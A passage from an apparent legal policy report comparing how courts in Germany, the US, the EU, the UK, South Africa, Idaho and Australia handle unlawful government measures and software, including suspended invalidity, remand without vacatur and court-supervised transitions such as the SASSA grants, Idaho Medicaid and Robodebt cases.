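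In the meantime, the court imposed limits. Police could run a preventive search only if specific facts suggested that someone had committed a particularly serious offence and that similar offences would follow, endangering lives or the security of the state. An officer had to explain in writing why the case qualified and why the chosen data suited it. Nobody could use information from bugged homes, tapped phones, telephone traffic records, undercover officers or similarly intrusive sources.

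The court based these limits on Hesse's existing practice and then tightened them. It had just found that practice inadequate as a permanent standard, so the interim rules were probably still more permissive than the constitution would ordinarily allow. They did not require anyone outside the police to approve a search. In Hong Kong's terms, they look more like temporary validity than a postponed declaration, because the provision "continues to apply" and gives a legal basis to officers who respect the limits.

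### What Hesse enacted

Hesse met its deadline with eleven weeks to spare. On 20 June 2023 the governing parties, the Christian Democrats and the Greens, proposed a new section 25a as a late amendment to a larger security bill, and it took effect on 12 July. The state's data protection commissioner had given evidence to the constitutional court but had no chance to comment on the text. According to the Hessischer Beauftragter für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit's *52. Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz* (2024), parliament skipped a public hearing on the amendment. Before the vote, the Humanistische Union, a civil rights group, called the fast procedure undemocratic in its *Offener Brief an die Abgeordneten des Hessischen Landtags*.

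The new law is much longer than the old one. Police may search to avert a concrete danger, to stop significant crimes that meet a test close to the court's standard of identifiable danger, or to prevent serious crimes when facts suggest someone will commit them. A person has to start every search and record the reason for it. The software must follow steps that humans have defined, and it may not connect directly to the internet. It also may not use data from bugged homes or from remote searches of computers.

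The new law is looser in some respects than the interim rules, which the court had said did not bind the legislature. The interim rules kept all information from tapped phones out of preventive searches. The new law permits telecommunications data as a source and, for preventive searches, expressly excludes only traffic data, the records of who contacted whom and when. It leaves many further limits to an administrative regulation that the authorities must publish.

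Critics concentrate on that last feature. In *Information and resources on automated data analysis*, GFF complains that the legislature left essential rules to the police themselves, and the group filed a new constitutional complaint in June 2024. The Chaos Computer Club (2026), an association of hackers, argues in an opinion on the law that terms such as "automated data analysis" could describe a simple query or an opaque self-learning system, so nobody can tell from the text how intrusive a search will be. In its *Normenkontrollantrag* (2025), the Green group in the state parliament (Bündnis 90/Die Grünen im Hessischen Landtag) asks Hesse's own constitutional court to review section 25a and other parts of the police act, even though the Greens were one of the parties behind the 2023 amendment.

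*Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) describes a wide variety of new federal and state rules since the ruling, two of which, Hesse's and Bavaria's, already face constitutional complaints. According to GFF, the Bavarian police used a Palantir platform for at least a year without any legal basis. North Rhine-Westphalia rewrote its law in late 2025, and in February 2026 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear a complaint that GFF had filed against that state's law in 2022.

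More than three years after the ruling, Hesse's police were still using hessenDATA and its legal basis was still in dispute. n-tv's *Debatte über Polizei-Software "Hessendata" wieder im Fokus* (2026) reports that the state's Palantir licence is due to run out in 2027. Its expiry may settle the matter before the legal dispute is resolved.

### Do legislatures meet the deadline?

Hong Kong's legislature came much closer to missing its deadline. It debated for almost four full days and passed a new surveillance law on 6 August 2006, two days before the suspension ended. The law took effect on 9 August, according to the Hong Kong Government.

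Canadian governments have sometimes needed more time than the Supreme Court first gave them. After *Feeney*, a 1997 case on police searches of homes, the court extended a six-month suspension by up to a month. In *Carter*, it struck down the ban on assisted dying but suspended the ruling for a year. When the government asked for an extension, the court granted four more months, a decision Ettel (2017) examines.

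| Ruling | Time first given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Feeney*, Canada | 6 months | Extended by up to 1 month |
| Permit fees, South Africa | 6 months | The minister missed the date |
| Surveillance, Hong Kong | 6 months | New law passed 2 days before the end |
| *Carter*, Canada | 12 months | Extended by 4 months |
| Police data analysis, Hesse | 7½ months | New law in force 11 weeks early; again under challenge |

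Five prominent cases are not enough to estimate a success rate. Suspensions return to court mainly when something has gone wrong, so case law probably makes legislatures look slower than they are.

A legislature can meet the deadline without repairing the law. The German court set conditions for the interim period and explained what a valid law would need, but the replacement could take effect without its approval. Anyone who thought the new section 25a was no better had to file a new complaint, and police could keep using the platform while that complaint was pending.

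### Who bears the delay

The main objection to suspension is that people have to live with a violation that a court has already confirmed, while the government responsible loses its reason to hurry. The usual reply is that immediate invalidity can hurt the same people.

The case for suspending invalidity is strong when people need what the law provides. In *Schachter*, striking down a benefit would have taken it away from its recipients without helping the person left out. Shutting down an unlawful AI system that processes welfare claims can raise the same problem.

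The case for suspending invalidity is much weaker for surveillance and detention. Further hessenDATA searches mostly benefit potential victims of crime and do little for the people whose records turn up. In *Swain*, patients stayed locked up so that other people would be safer. A court may sometimes be justified in imposing such a burden, but it should acknowledge that it is asking one group to bear a loss for another. The Hong Kong judges would be more reluctant to suspend a ruling against unlawful detention than one against unlawful surveillance, because losing physical liberty is worse than losing private communication.

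The worry that suspension takes pressure off legislatures has less support. Hong Kong's government left its 1997 statute unused for nine years, yet the legislature passed a new law within six months of the first ruling against the old one, and Hesse's legislature took less than five months. Nobody can know whether immediate invalidity would have been quicker, but a fixed date did not stop either legislature from acting. Open-ended suspensions are riskier, and the Hong Kong court generally preferred a fixed period because it keeps the situation "under better control". Liability also helps, because a government that may owe damages for each unlawful search has a reason to finish the new law early.

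Exempting a claimant is harder with software like hessenDATA than it was in G's case. The authorities could exempt G by deleting his entry from a register and no longer requiring him to report. The German court ordered no such exemption for the people who had complained about Hesse's law. To exempt them, the police would have had to find every entry about them, including entries for witnesses to an accident or callers on someone else's phone, and keep those entries out of 2,099 users' searches.

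## Unlawful official decisions that courts leave in effect

The German ruling on police software concerned a statute, but often the unlawful act is a single official decision. A regulator might approve a medical tool without the review that the law requires, or an agency might issue a permit for poor reasons. Courts normally cancel such decisions but can sometimes leave them in effect, and the rules for when they can do so differ between the US, the EU and Britain.

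### United States: the Allied-Signal test

The Administrative Procedure Act requires US courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action, which most courts take to mean vacating it. The alternative is *remand without vacatur*, in which the court sends the decision back to the agency to fix but leaves it in effect in the meantime.

The usual test comes from *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, which the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, decided in 1993. The commission had charged nuclear companies annual fees without properly explaining its exemptions. The court thought a good explanation might exist, and vacatur would have forced the commission to refund money it might never recover, so the fees stayed. The D.C. Circuit's *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (2021) restates the two factors that a court weighs:

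- **Seriousness of the defect.** How much does the flaw make the court doubt that the agency chose correctly? Judges often ask whether there is a significant possibility that the agency can justify its decision on a second attempt.
- **Disruption.** What would go wrong if the court cancelled the decision now and the agency later made the same decision again?

Neither side has to win on both. Because vacatur is the default, the agency and its allies must prove that it is unnecessary.

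The D.C. Circuit had acted on similar reasoning before 1993. It once found the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s reasoning about an emergency exercise at the Seabrook power plant inadequate, but left the plant's operating licences in effect. According to the NRC, the court did not want to impose an "immensely disruptive interim status quo".

Suppose a federal regulator approves an AI tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and 200 hospitals install it. A patients' group then proves in court that the regulator ignored a study in which the tool ranked people with dementia too low. If the regulator had good grounds to doubt the study but never wrote them down, it can probably repair the approval by explaining them. If it approved the tool without a clinical trial that the law required, no explanation can fix that, and the defect is serious enough to weigh strongly in favor of vacating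 (cancelling) the approval.

How much disruption vacating the approval would cause depends on how quickly hospitals could replace the tool. Suppose nurses at 160 of the hospitals still rank patients by hand on some shifts and could take over fully within a week, while the other 40 hospitals would need four months to train staff. Vacatur would cause little trouble at the 160 but might lead to deaths at the 40. US courts sometimes vacate only part of a decision, so a judge might leave the approval in effect for the 40, if it can be divided that way. She should also consider the patients with dementia whom the tool would continue to rank too low at those hospitals.

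An agency can take much longer than expected to repair an unlawful decision that a court has left in effect. Daugirdas (2005), in a law review article on the remedy, cites research showing that courts often send decisions back after the agency has closed the file and moved its staff to other work. The agency is also not supposed to favour its old decision just because that decision is still in effect, as the D.C. Circuit told the Environmental Protection Agency in 1991 when it left some unlawful exemptions in place.

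### A cancelled easement and a working pipeline

The Dakota Access Pipeline carries about half a million barrels of oil a day from North Dakota to Illinois. It passes under Lake Oahe, half a mile north of the Standing Rock Sioux reservation, which gets its drinking water from the lake. The owner needed an easement from the US Army Corps of Engineers to cross the federal land there. The Corps granted one in February 2017 without preparing a full environmental impact statement, and oil was flowing by the middle of the year.

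Standing Rock had sued in 2016, and other tribes joined the case. In 2017 Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found gaps in the Corps's analysis but left the easement in effect, because he thought the Corps had a serious chance of filling them. The Corps spent more than a year trying and failed. In *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (2020), Boasberg vacated the easement and gave the owner 30 days to empty the pipeline.

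The owner told Boasberg that a shutdown could lose it $643 million in the second half of 2020 and $1.4 billion in 2021, and that oil producers would have to shut as many as 5,400 wells. The tribes replied that the pandemic had already shut about that many. Boasberg did not settle the dispute. He accepted that a shutdown would do real harm, but thought the harm would be limited because the Corps expected to finish the impact statement in thirteen months. He also feared that if financial losses were enough to save an unlawful permit, companies would build as fast as they could and then cite what they had spent as a reason to keep the permit.

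The owner cited a 2019 case in which another judge had left an unlawful permit for a power line in effect. Vacating that permit could have left hundreds of thousands of people with unreliable electricity, though they had done nothing to cause the problem. Boasberg saw no such group in the pipeline case. The losses he had heard about would fall mainly on the owner and the oil industry, which had relied on the pipeline during the lawsuit.

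The D.C. Circuit put the shutdown on hold on 5 August 2020, the deadline for emptying the pipeline, so the oil kept flowing. In January 2021 the court reversed the shutdown order but upheld the vacatur of the easement. Vacating an operating permit would have forced the pipeline to stop operating, but the easement only gave it a right to cross federal land. Without the easement, the pipeline was an "encroachment" whether or not it carried oil, and the Corps had to decide what to do about that. To stop the oil himself, Boasberg would have had to meet the separate legal test for an injunction.

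That test shifted the burden of proof to the tribes, who had to show that they would probably suffer irreparable harm if the oil kept flowing. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (2021), Boasberg held that they had not shown this. For a spill to harm them, oil would have to leak in quantity, rise 92 feet to the lakebed and escape containment. Between 2010 and 2020, there was one reported leak, of 1.7 barrels, from oil pipelines installed by the same drilling method. The tribes argued that even an unlikely spill would be catastrophic. Boasberg agreed that severity can matter, but he knew of no case in which a harm this improbable had met the test. The Corps could have stopped the oil without proving that irreparable harm was likely, and he criticised it for refusing to decide whether to do so.

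The Corps published its final impact statement in December 2025, after about sixty-five months instead of the expected thirteen. The Corps granted a new easement in May 2026, and according to KFGO's *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe files lawsuit to shut down Dakota Access Pipeline* (2026), the pipeline has operated continuously since 2017. News From The States' *Army Corps grants final approval* reports that a judge rejected an intervening lawsuit because the Corps was free to let the pipeline run without an easement while it finished the study. The tribe sued again in October 2026.

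Cancelling an AI system's approval stops its use only if the law makes use depend on approval. If the law only forbids selling an unapproved triage tool, hospitals could keep using the copies they have, much as they could after a withdrawal without a recall. People who fear a rare but disastrous failure may also be unable to get an injunction, even if a court agrees that the approval was unlawful.

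### The dispute over vacatur

US courts may soon lose some of their power to cancel official decisions. In 2022 the US Solicitor General argued that judges may set a regulation aside only for the parties in the case. Chief Justice Roberts called that position "fairly radical", according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025). In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court restricted injunctions that protect people outside the lawsuit but expressly left open whether courts may vacate a regulation, which cancels it for everyone.

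Lower courts have continued to grant relief that covers everyone (law firm Crowell & Moring, *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief Available*, 2026). The court that ruled for Anthropic in August 2026 also treated vacatur as an available remedy. But a federal judge in Florida thinks vacatur of agency rules probably violates the constitution, even if Congress authorises it (Blackman, *District Court Declares Vacatur (Likely) Unconstitutional*, 2026). The Trump administration has asked the Supreme Court to rule on whether judges may vacate rules for everyone (Law360, *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*).

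Whether a court vacates an unlawful decision matters most to people whom the agency does not regulate. Nachmany (2025), in *Vacatur as Complete Relief*, considers what would happen if "set aside" meant only that a court must disregard an unlawful rule when the government tries to enforce it. A company could still defend itself against a rule that restricts it, but a patient harmed by an unlawfully approved triage tool could gain nothing, because nobody is enforcing the approval against her. A post on the legal blog Notice & Comment therefore argues that courts may vacate a decision when an injured third party cannot get complete relief any other way.

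The Supreme Court has made vacatur less likely in cases like Dakota Access. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a Utah railway, it said that a flawed impact statement does not necessarily require vacatur unless there is reason to think the agency might reject the project after fixing the statement. The pipeline's owner had made a similar argument and lost. The cases differ, though, because the railway's regulator had prepared an impact statement and the Corps had not.

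Congress can also bar courts from hearing a challenge at all. In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held that an immigration statute barred judges from reviewing the end of protected status for Haitians, except on constitutional grounds. If Congress put a similar clause in an AI statute, courts might never get to decide on a remedy.

### European Union: Article 264

Article 264 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU's Court of Justice to declare an act of an EU institution void when it annuls it, but the court may state which of the act's effects remain "definitive" if it considers this necessary. The article lists no factors for the court to weigh and sets no burden of proof. The court has also used this power in cases where a national court asked it whether an EU act was valid.

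In May 2006 the European Court of Justice annulled two EU decisions that let airlines pass passenger records to US border authorities. The European Parliament had complained about privacy, but the court annulled the decisions because the EU had used the wrong legal basis. The agreement with the United States bound the EU for 90 days after either side gave notice to end it, and an immediate annulment would have left airlines without a clear rule during that time. The court therefore let the decision approving the transfers stand until 30 September. Negotiators missed that date and reached a new agreement in early October.

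Fourteen years later, in *Schrems II*, the court again dealt with data transfers to the United States. It struck down the Privacy Shield, a European Commission decision that thousands of companies used to send personal data across the Atlantic, and refused to keep it in effect even briefly. This time the court had ruled on the substance, finding that US surveillance law did not protect Europeans adequately. It also saw no legal vacuum, because Article 49 of the EU's data protection regulation still allowed some transfers, for example with a person's explicit consent.

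Article 49 was a weak fallback because its exceptions are for particular situations, and a company that sends its whole payroll to a US server every night could hardly rely on them. Standard contracts approved by the Commission remained valid, but exporters had to check whether they gave enough protection in the country concerned. The court did not estimate how many companies could rely on the Article 49 exceptions. It considered it enough that the law offered some alternative, whether or not companies were ready to use it.

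National measures follow stricter rules. If a Belgian permit breaches EU law, a Belgian court may keep it in effect only where the Court of Justice allows this. The leading example is *Inter-Environnement Wallonie* (2019), about two old nuclear reactors at Doel, near Antwerp. Belgium had extended their lives by ten years without the environmental assessment that EU law required. It did so by statute, but the statute worked much like a permit. The Court of Justice said a national court could keep the extension in effect only if:

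1. closing the reactors would create a "genuine and serious threat" that the country's electricity supply would be interrupted;
2. Belgium could not avoid the threat by other means, including imports from the rest of the EU market; and
3. the extension stayed in effect no longer than strictly necessary to correct the breach.

These conditions are close to this report's definition of dependence because they require serious loss and no adequate substitute. Lost revenue for the plant's owner would not meet them. In 2020 Belgium's Constitutional Court annulled the statute but left its effects in place until the end of 2022 at the latest, to allow time for the assessment.

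A year after Doel, in *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court of Justice refused to let national courts temporarily keep in effect rules that made telecoms companies store nearly everyone's traffic and location data. The French part of the case also covered software that scanned such data for signs of terrorism. The Belgian court had asked whether it could temporarily keep Belgium's law in effect, and the government could argue that police needed the stored data. The Court of Justice answered that doing so would prolong a serious interference with fundamental rights. It distinguished Doel because an authority can carry out a missing environmental assessment later, but no later procedure can make storing everyone's data lawful.

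The four outcomes are best explained by whether the legal defect could be repaired without changing what the measure did. A new legal basis could support the same passenger-data transfers, and an assessment might have approved the same reactors. The Privacy Shield and the data-storage rules, however, were unlawful because of what they allowed. The availability of alternatives also mattered, but much less consistently. The court required proof that Belgium had no other source of power, yet accepted Article 49 as an alternative to the Privacy Shield with little inquiry.

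A triage tool that lacks a required assessment would resemble the Doel case. A face-recognition service built on unlawfully collected photographs would be closer to *La Quadrature*, and its customers' dependence would probably not justify keeping it in operation. Even that ruling did not force an immediate stop everywhere. In April 2021, France's highest administrative court gave the government six months to change the rules that the court had found unlawful.

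### United Kingdom: from refusal to a new power

British courts were long reluctant to delay the effect of their rulings. In January 2010 the Supreme Court held that the Treasury had frozen the assets of suspected terrorists under orders that went beyond the powers Parliament had given it. The Treasury asked the court to suspend the ruling, partly because banks might release the money before Parliament could act.

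In *Ahmed v HM Treasury (No 2)*, the court refused by six to one to suspend its judgment against the government's asset-freezing orders. Lord Phillips explained that the orders had no legal force whatever the court did. A suspension would not change that, but it might lead banks to believe they still had to obey. The court, he said, should not lend itself to a procedure "designed to obfuscate the effect of its judgment". Lord Hope dissented. Within six days, Parliament passed an emergency statute that treated the main terrorism orders as valid until the end of the year.

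Judges could already withhold a remedy altogether. In *Hurley and Moore*, a case about university tuition fees, the High Court found that ministers had breached a duty but declined to cancel ("quash") their regulations because doing so would cause "administrative chaos". According to the law firm Browne Jacobson, a government-commissioned review cited the case as one where a delayed order would have been more suitable. Refusing to quash sets no deadline for the government to put things right.

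In 2022 Parliament gave courts the missing power by adding section 29A to the *Senior Courts Act 1981*. A court may now postpone quashing a decision until a set date, limit the retrospective effect of quashing it, or both, and may attach conditions. Until that date, everyone must treat the decision as if it had always been valid. Once the date passes, the decision is void from the beginning unless the court has limited the retrospective effect. Officials who rely on the decision are therefore legally protected during the suspension but may lose that protection afterwards.

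Before suspending an order, the court must consider the nature of the defect, harm to good administration, the interests of people who would gain from quashing the decision and of those who relied on it, and anything the authority has done or promised to do. The list does not cover who must prove disruption.

Doughty Street Chambers' *Suspended quashing orders and rolling judicial review* describes a 2023 case in which the power to suspend a quashing order worked well. Kent County Council had a legal duty to care for children who arrived in England alone to seek asylum. It had agreed with the Home Office to accept only a limited number, and the Home Office routinely put the rest in hotels. The charity ECPAT UK won a ruling that these arrangements were unlawful. Everyone agreed that ending them at once would be counterproductive, because the children in hotels could then not be moved into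 the care of other councils.

Mr Justice Chamberlain suspended his orders for only three weeks, with strict conditions to keep unlawful treatment to a minimum. He made the council and the Home Office file evidence of every step they had taken and called them back for a hearing. There he let one order take effect on time, briefly extended the suspension of the other with everyone's agreement, and scheduled another hearing because he feared the two authorities would go back to blaming each other.

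The children whose rights were at stake stood to gain from the delay, which made suspension easy to defend. Other people whose rights are at stake may only be harmed by it. While Parliament was debating the power to suspend quashing orders, the legal charity Public Law Project's *Judicial Review and Courts Bill* (2021) gave the example of regulations that let ministers withhold a pension from someone merely charged with an offence. Ministers had never done so before a court quashed the regulations, but a suspended order would have let them do it while they prepared new ones.

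### Who proves the disruption

| Decision before the court | What the court weighs | Who must prove it |
|---|---|---|
| US: vacate an agency decision | Seriousness of the defect; disruption | The agency and its allies must show that vacatur is unnecessary. |
| US: order a halt by injunction | Likely irreparable harm, other remedies, the balance of hardships and the public interest | The challenger |
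| EU: keep effects of an EU act | Whether this is "necessary", for example to avoid a legal vacuum | No set rule |
| EU: keep a national measure that lacks an environmental assessment | A serious threat to supply, with no alternative | No set rule, but the conditions are strict. |
| UK: suspend quashing | The factors in section 29A | No set rule |

Regardless of the formal rule, the evidence of disruption usually comes from the party that benefits from delay. Dakota Access's owner calculated its own losses, and the Corps supplied the thirteen-month estimate that made a shutdown seem tolerable. The tribes could hire an expert on oil markets and cite news reports about closed wells, but a patients' group has no similar way to find out how many nurses can still prioritize emergency patients without AI.

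A burden of proof helps only if the judge is willing to rule against a party with poor evidence, which is hard when a mistake could leave patients untreated. Chamberlain's approach is more practical because a three-week suspension followed by a hearing gives an authority little time to benefit from an exaggerated claim. But it takes a lot of court time, and he thought such supervision should be rare.

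Evidence about the harm of leaving a decision in effect can be missing because the agency did not do a study that the law required. In the pipeline case, the risk of a spill was hard to measure partly because the Corps had skipped such a study. The missing evidence helped the tribes when they asked for vacatur but hurt them when they asked for an injunction, because Boasberg held that missing information does not prove likely harm. Patients who challenge an AI tool approved without a clinical trial could likewise have to prove the error rate that the trial should have measured.

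## Court-supervised transitions for public service systems

Court supervision like Mr Justice Chamberlain's in the Kent case can last for years when stopping an unlawful public system would cut off money or care that people depend on. The court sets the terms in a transition order, which allows continued use of the system on condition that work proceeds on a lawful replacement. The best-documented examples involve a payment contract and a budget formula rather than modern AI, but a judge who found a welfare office's AI system unlawful would have much the same choices.

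### South Africa's social grants

In February 2012 the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) hired a private company, Cash Paymaster Services, to pay social grants throughout the country for five years. About 15 million people depended on the grants, as Justice Froneman noted in the Constitutional Court's first judgment on the contract, *AllPay 1*. By 2017 the company was paying 17 million people, according to SAnews' *Minister Dlamini welcomes ConCourt judgement* (2017).

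AllPay, a losing bidder, challenged the award, and in November 2013 the court found it invalid. SASSA had not checked Cash Paymaster's claimed black economic empowerment credentials, which count in South African public tenders. It had also sent bidders an unclear notice about biometric checks on recipients. As a result, only Cash Paymaster reached the second stage, and SASSA had no other price to compare with its bid. Recipients received their grants despite both faults.

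Before choosing a remedy in *Allpay Consolidated Investment Holdings (Pty) Ltd and Others v Chief Executive Officer* (2014), or *AllPay 2*, the Constitutional Court of South Africa asked how long it would take to replace Cash Paymaster. AllPay said nine and a half months at most, from rewriting the tender to handing over the work. SASSA, which wanted to keep the contract, said at least two years. Cash Paymaster said a new tender alone would take at least a year. The judges said they could not settle factual disputes of this kind.

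The court made an order that did not depend on who was right. It declared the contract invalid, suspended that declaration, and gave SASSA 30 days to start a new tender with new committees. The court would follow their progress every quarter. If SASSA chose a new company, that company would take over. If it chose no one, Cash Paymaster would continue until the contract's original end date, 31 March 2017, and SASSA would have to tell the court when it could pay the grants itself. Rerunning the tender would cost an estimated R5 million to R10 million, which the court thought justifiable given the sums at stake. AllPay's expert claimed that AllPay's bid would have saved R926 million over five years.

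The court also required the new contract to last five years. Only Cash Paymaster could have bid profitably on a contract covering just the short time left on the old one, so it would have won again simply because it was the incumbent. This is close to Arthur's lock-in, and the court addressed it by making the contract worth more to bidders.

The court rejected Cash Paymaster's argument that it could stop providing the service if its contract was void. Because the company was performing a public function and recipients had become "increasingly dependent" on it, it had a constitutional duty to keep a workable system going until another was ready. It should not lose money by doing so, but it had no right to benefit from an unlawful contract, and it had to file audited accounts of what it earned.

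### The missing replacement

In October 2015 SASSA decided not to award the new tender. It told the court it would take over the payments itself by the end of March 2017. The court accepted this assurance on 25 November and ended its supervision.

By April 2016 the manager in charge of the takeover knew SASSA would miss the deadline. According to Froneman and Madlanga (2017) in *Black Sash Trust v Minister of Social Development and Others*, Cash Paymaster warned the agency in May, and SASSA's own lawyers advised it more than once to go back to court. The minister, Bathabile Dlamini, said she learned of the problem only in October. SASSA finally applied to the court on 28 February 2017. A day later, on her instructions, it tried to withdraw the application. The Black Sash Trust, a human rights organisation, had meanwhile brought its own case.

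The court heard that case on 15 March and ruled two days later, with two weeks left on the contract. The state-owned post office said it could take over the payments soon, but the judges had no way to assess the claim. They accepted that only Cash Paymaster could pay the grants on 1 April, and extended the suspension for twelve months on these terms:

| Subject | Terms of the 2017 order |
|---|---|
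| Price | The old price continued. Cash Paymaster could ask the National Treasury to recommend a different one, and the Treasury then had 21 days to report to the court. |
| Data | Recipients' data could serve only to pay grants or for other purposes that the minister approved under the law. Nobody could invite recipients to "opt in" to sharing it for marketing. |
| Reporting | Every three months the minister and SASSA had to state on oath what they had done, what they would do next and by when, and explain any date they had missed. They had to report important changes immediately. |
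| Monitoring | The Auditor-General and independent experts had to evaluate both the payments and the search for a replacement, and report to the court every three months. |
| Profit | Cash Paymaster had to file audited accounts within 30 days of finishing and open its books to SASSA's auditors. |

The majority admitted that the order was near the limit of the court's power because it imposed duties that neither side had agreed to. However, SASSA and the company could have agreed to the same terms under the court's supervision if anyone had applied to the court earlier.

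Well before the new deadline, the experts told the court that SASSA was not cooperating with their requests for information. In November 2017 the court demanded monthly reports and a contingency plan in case the handover failed. In February 2018 SASSA asked for six more months, this time only for people who collected their grants in cash. It had known since September that the post office could not provide that service, but it did not advertise for another company until 24 January.

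In *South African Social Security Agency and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Jafta, 2018), the court granted the agency (SASSA) a six-month extension because about 2.8 million poor people might otherwise have gone unpaid, through no fault of their own. Nearly every other factor the court considered weighed against SASSA, including its poor explanation and the lack of any assurance that it would meet the next deadline. At the hearing on 6 March, SASSA's lawyer said that no contingency plan existed and that there would be chaos without an extension. Three days later, the agency filed a contingency plan. Jafta, plainly exasperated, inferred that SASSA wanted to force the court to give it more time, as it had the year before.

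Cash Paymaster's work under the contract ended on 30 September 2018, eighteen months after the unlawful contract was due to expire.

### Costs and profits

The court ordered SASSA to pay the legal costs of the 2018 application. It did not order Dlamini or the agency's acting head to pay personally, because neither had shown bad faith or gross negligence. For the 2017 case, however, it ordered Dlamini to personally pay a fifth of the applicants' costs.

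Recovering the company's profit took much longer. Auditors certified a profit of R705 million for the original five years, a profit of R104 million for the twelve-month extension, and a loss of R557 million for the last six months, leaving a net profit of about R253 million. An accounting firm that SASSA hired to verify these figures suggested the true profit might be R800 million higher. It also suspected that Cash Paymaster had shifted profits to its parent company, which was not a party to the earlier orders. The National Treasury would not approve the firm's report, and the argument over missing documents went on for years.

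In April 2026 the court ended the accounting of Cash Paymaster's profit. Majiedt (2026), in *Black Sash Trust and Another v Minister of Social Development and Others*, started from the certified profit, adjusted it for several disputed items and ordered the company to refund R81.3 million. The company may keep anything it wins in a pending claim for a higher price. It had been in liquidation since October 2020, with undisputed assets of R51 million and proved claims of R779 million against it. If the tax authority's separate claim succeeds, SASSA may receive nothing. Freedom Under Law (2026), one of the groups behind the case, welcomed the judgment as a deterrent, "despite the fact that it has taken 12 years". The prospect of such a judgment may not do much to deter a company that expects to be insolvent before it is made.

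### Idaho's care budgets

In Idaho, the court's main concern was to protect people from a faulty formula while the state looked for another. The state's Medicaid programme (public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities) pays for adults with developmental disabilities to live at home or in the community instead of an institution. According to the 2016 opinion in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, an assessor records information about each person every year, and software turns it into a budget that limits the care the state will pay for.

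After July 2011 the state cut some people's budgets, and in January 2012 a group of them sued. They needed to know how the state had calculated their budgets to contest them effectively, but officials at first called the formula a trade secret, according to the Associated Press (2016). Richard Eppink, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, later said the state had discarded two-thirds of the historical records behind the formula because they contained errors or made no sense.

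In March 2016 the federal court held that the tool was so unreliable and arbitrary that using it violated the constitutional right to due process, which requires the state to treat people fairly before taking away something they are entitled to. The court also held that the notices telling people about the cuts were inadequate, and that the state had to make sure each person had a suitable representative before confirming a cut.

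The two sides then agreed to keep the formula running but make it largely harmless. The court had already ordered the state to restore the plaintiffs' budgets to their level before July 2011, according to the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2016). The settlement, which the court approved in January 2017, extended similar protection to everyone in the programme for a "bridge period" lasting until a new tool is in use. In *About the KW Lawsuit*, the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare tells participants that their budgets will stay at the highest level they have received since 1 July 2011.

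A man who had a $40,000 budget before the cuts keeps it if the formula now gives him $28,000, but if the formula gives him $45,000, he gets the higher amount. The protection seems weaker for someone who joined the programme later, because all her budgets may have come from the faulty formula.

### A timetable that kept moving

The settlement set a goal for the state to put a new tool in place within 24 months, or by roughly 2019. If the state had not done so by January 2020, the plaintiffs could ask the court for a firm deadline. Judge B. Lynn Winmill eventually set one for June 2022, which the state also missed.

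The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) gives a fairly sympathetic account of how the state came to use an assessment with a manual that participants couldn't read. A working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers compared three assessments, and the state picked the Supports Intensity Scale. The ACLU of Idaho, which represents the plaintiffs, says 20 states were using it. Nobody in the group seems to have asked whether participants could read the user's manual. When the plaintiffs asked in 2021, the publisher refused. The court ruled for the plaintiffs, the publisher stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to start again.

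The South African court could forbid Cash Paymaster to stop providing its service because the company was performing a public function. Idaho's settlement bound the state but not the publisher that the state's replacement depended on. A welfare office that rents an AI model over the internet could easily be in Idaho's position, so a court should find out early whether it has power over the supplier and, if it does, bind the supplier too.

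Idaho chose some of the delay itself. Federal officials told the state that, because it had accepted extra pandemic funding, it would have to run the old and new assessments side by side for a time. The state decided this was too burdensome and put off the new tool until after March 2024, without asking the court to move the deadline. In March 2025 Winmill held the health department in contempt for failing to take every reasonable step. He called the decision close and ordered only that the department pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for one year of monitoring. He denied the plaintiffs' request to change the bridge-period rules because he thought the work would delay the new tool further. After thirteen years with the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best" when supervising agreements this complex.

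Winmill had appointed a special master, Ruby Moore, in November 2024. Her job is to help the two sides find a tool that participants can understand and to keep the work on schedule, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool*. No replacement was in use at the time of the contempt ruling. In September 2025 the state was still holding online briefings about the choice of assessment, and the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case page last updated in November 2025, describes the new system as not yet created.

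### Robodebt: an unlawful calculation that could simply stop

Australia's Robodebt scheme needed no transition order. Welfare payments there depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From 2015 the government compared benefit records with the annual incomes people had reported to the tax office. If someone did not supply payslips, the system divided the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights and demanded repayment of any benefits above what that average allowed.

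Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the second half, earning nothing. The government averaged her income over the whole year, treated her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, and billed her for benefits she had been fully entitled to.

In November 2019 the Australian government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone, and days later it conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt, against a woman named Deanna Amato, had no lawful basis. The government could stop immediately because nobody relied on the calculation for money or care. A separate process paid people's benefits, and it continued. Stopping left the government without money it had expected to recover, but it didn't cut off anyone's support. Officials could still check a suspicious case by obtaining payslips, or leave it alone.

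Repayment was harder, because staff had to work out which debts were based wholly or partly on averaging. In May 2020 the government promised to refund A$721 million. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class-action settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

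### Six parts of a transition order

The Canadian and German tests help a court decide whether to give more time. If it does, these cases suggest six things to put in the order. The benefits office from earlier, which needs 60 days to replace software that wrongly flags 2% of claims, shows how each might work.

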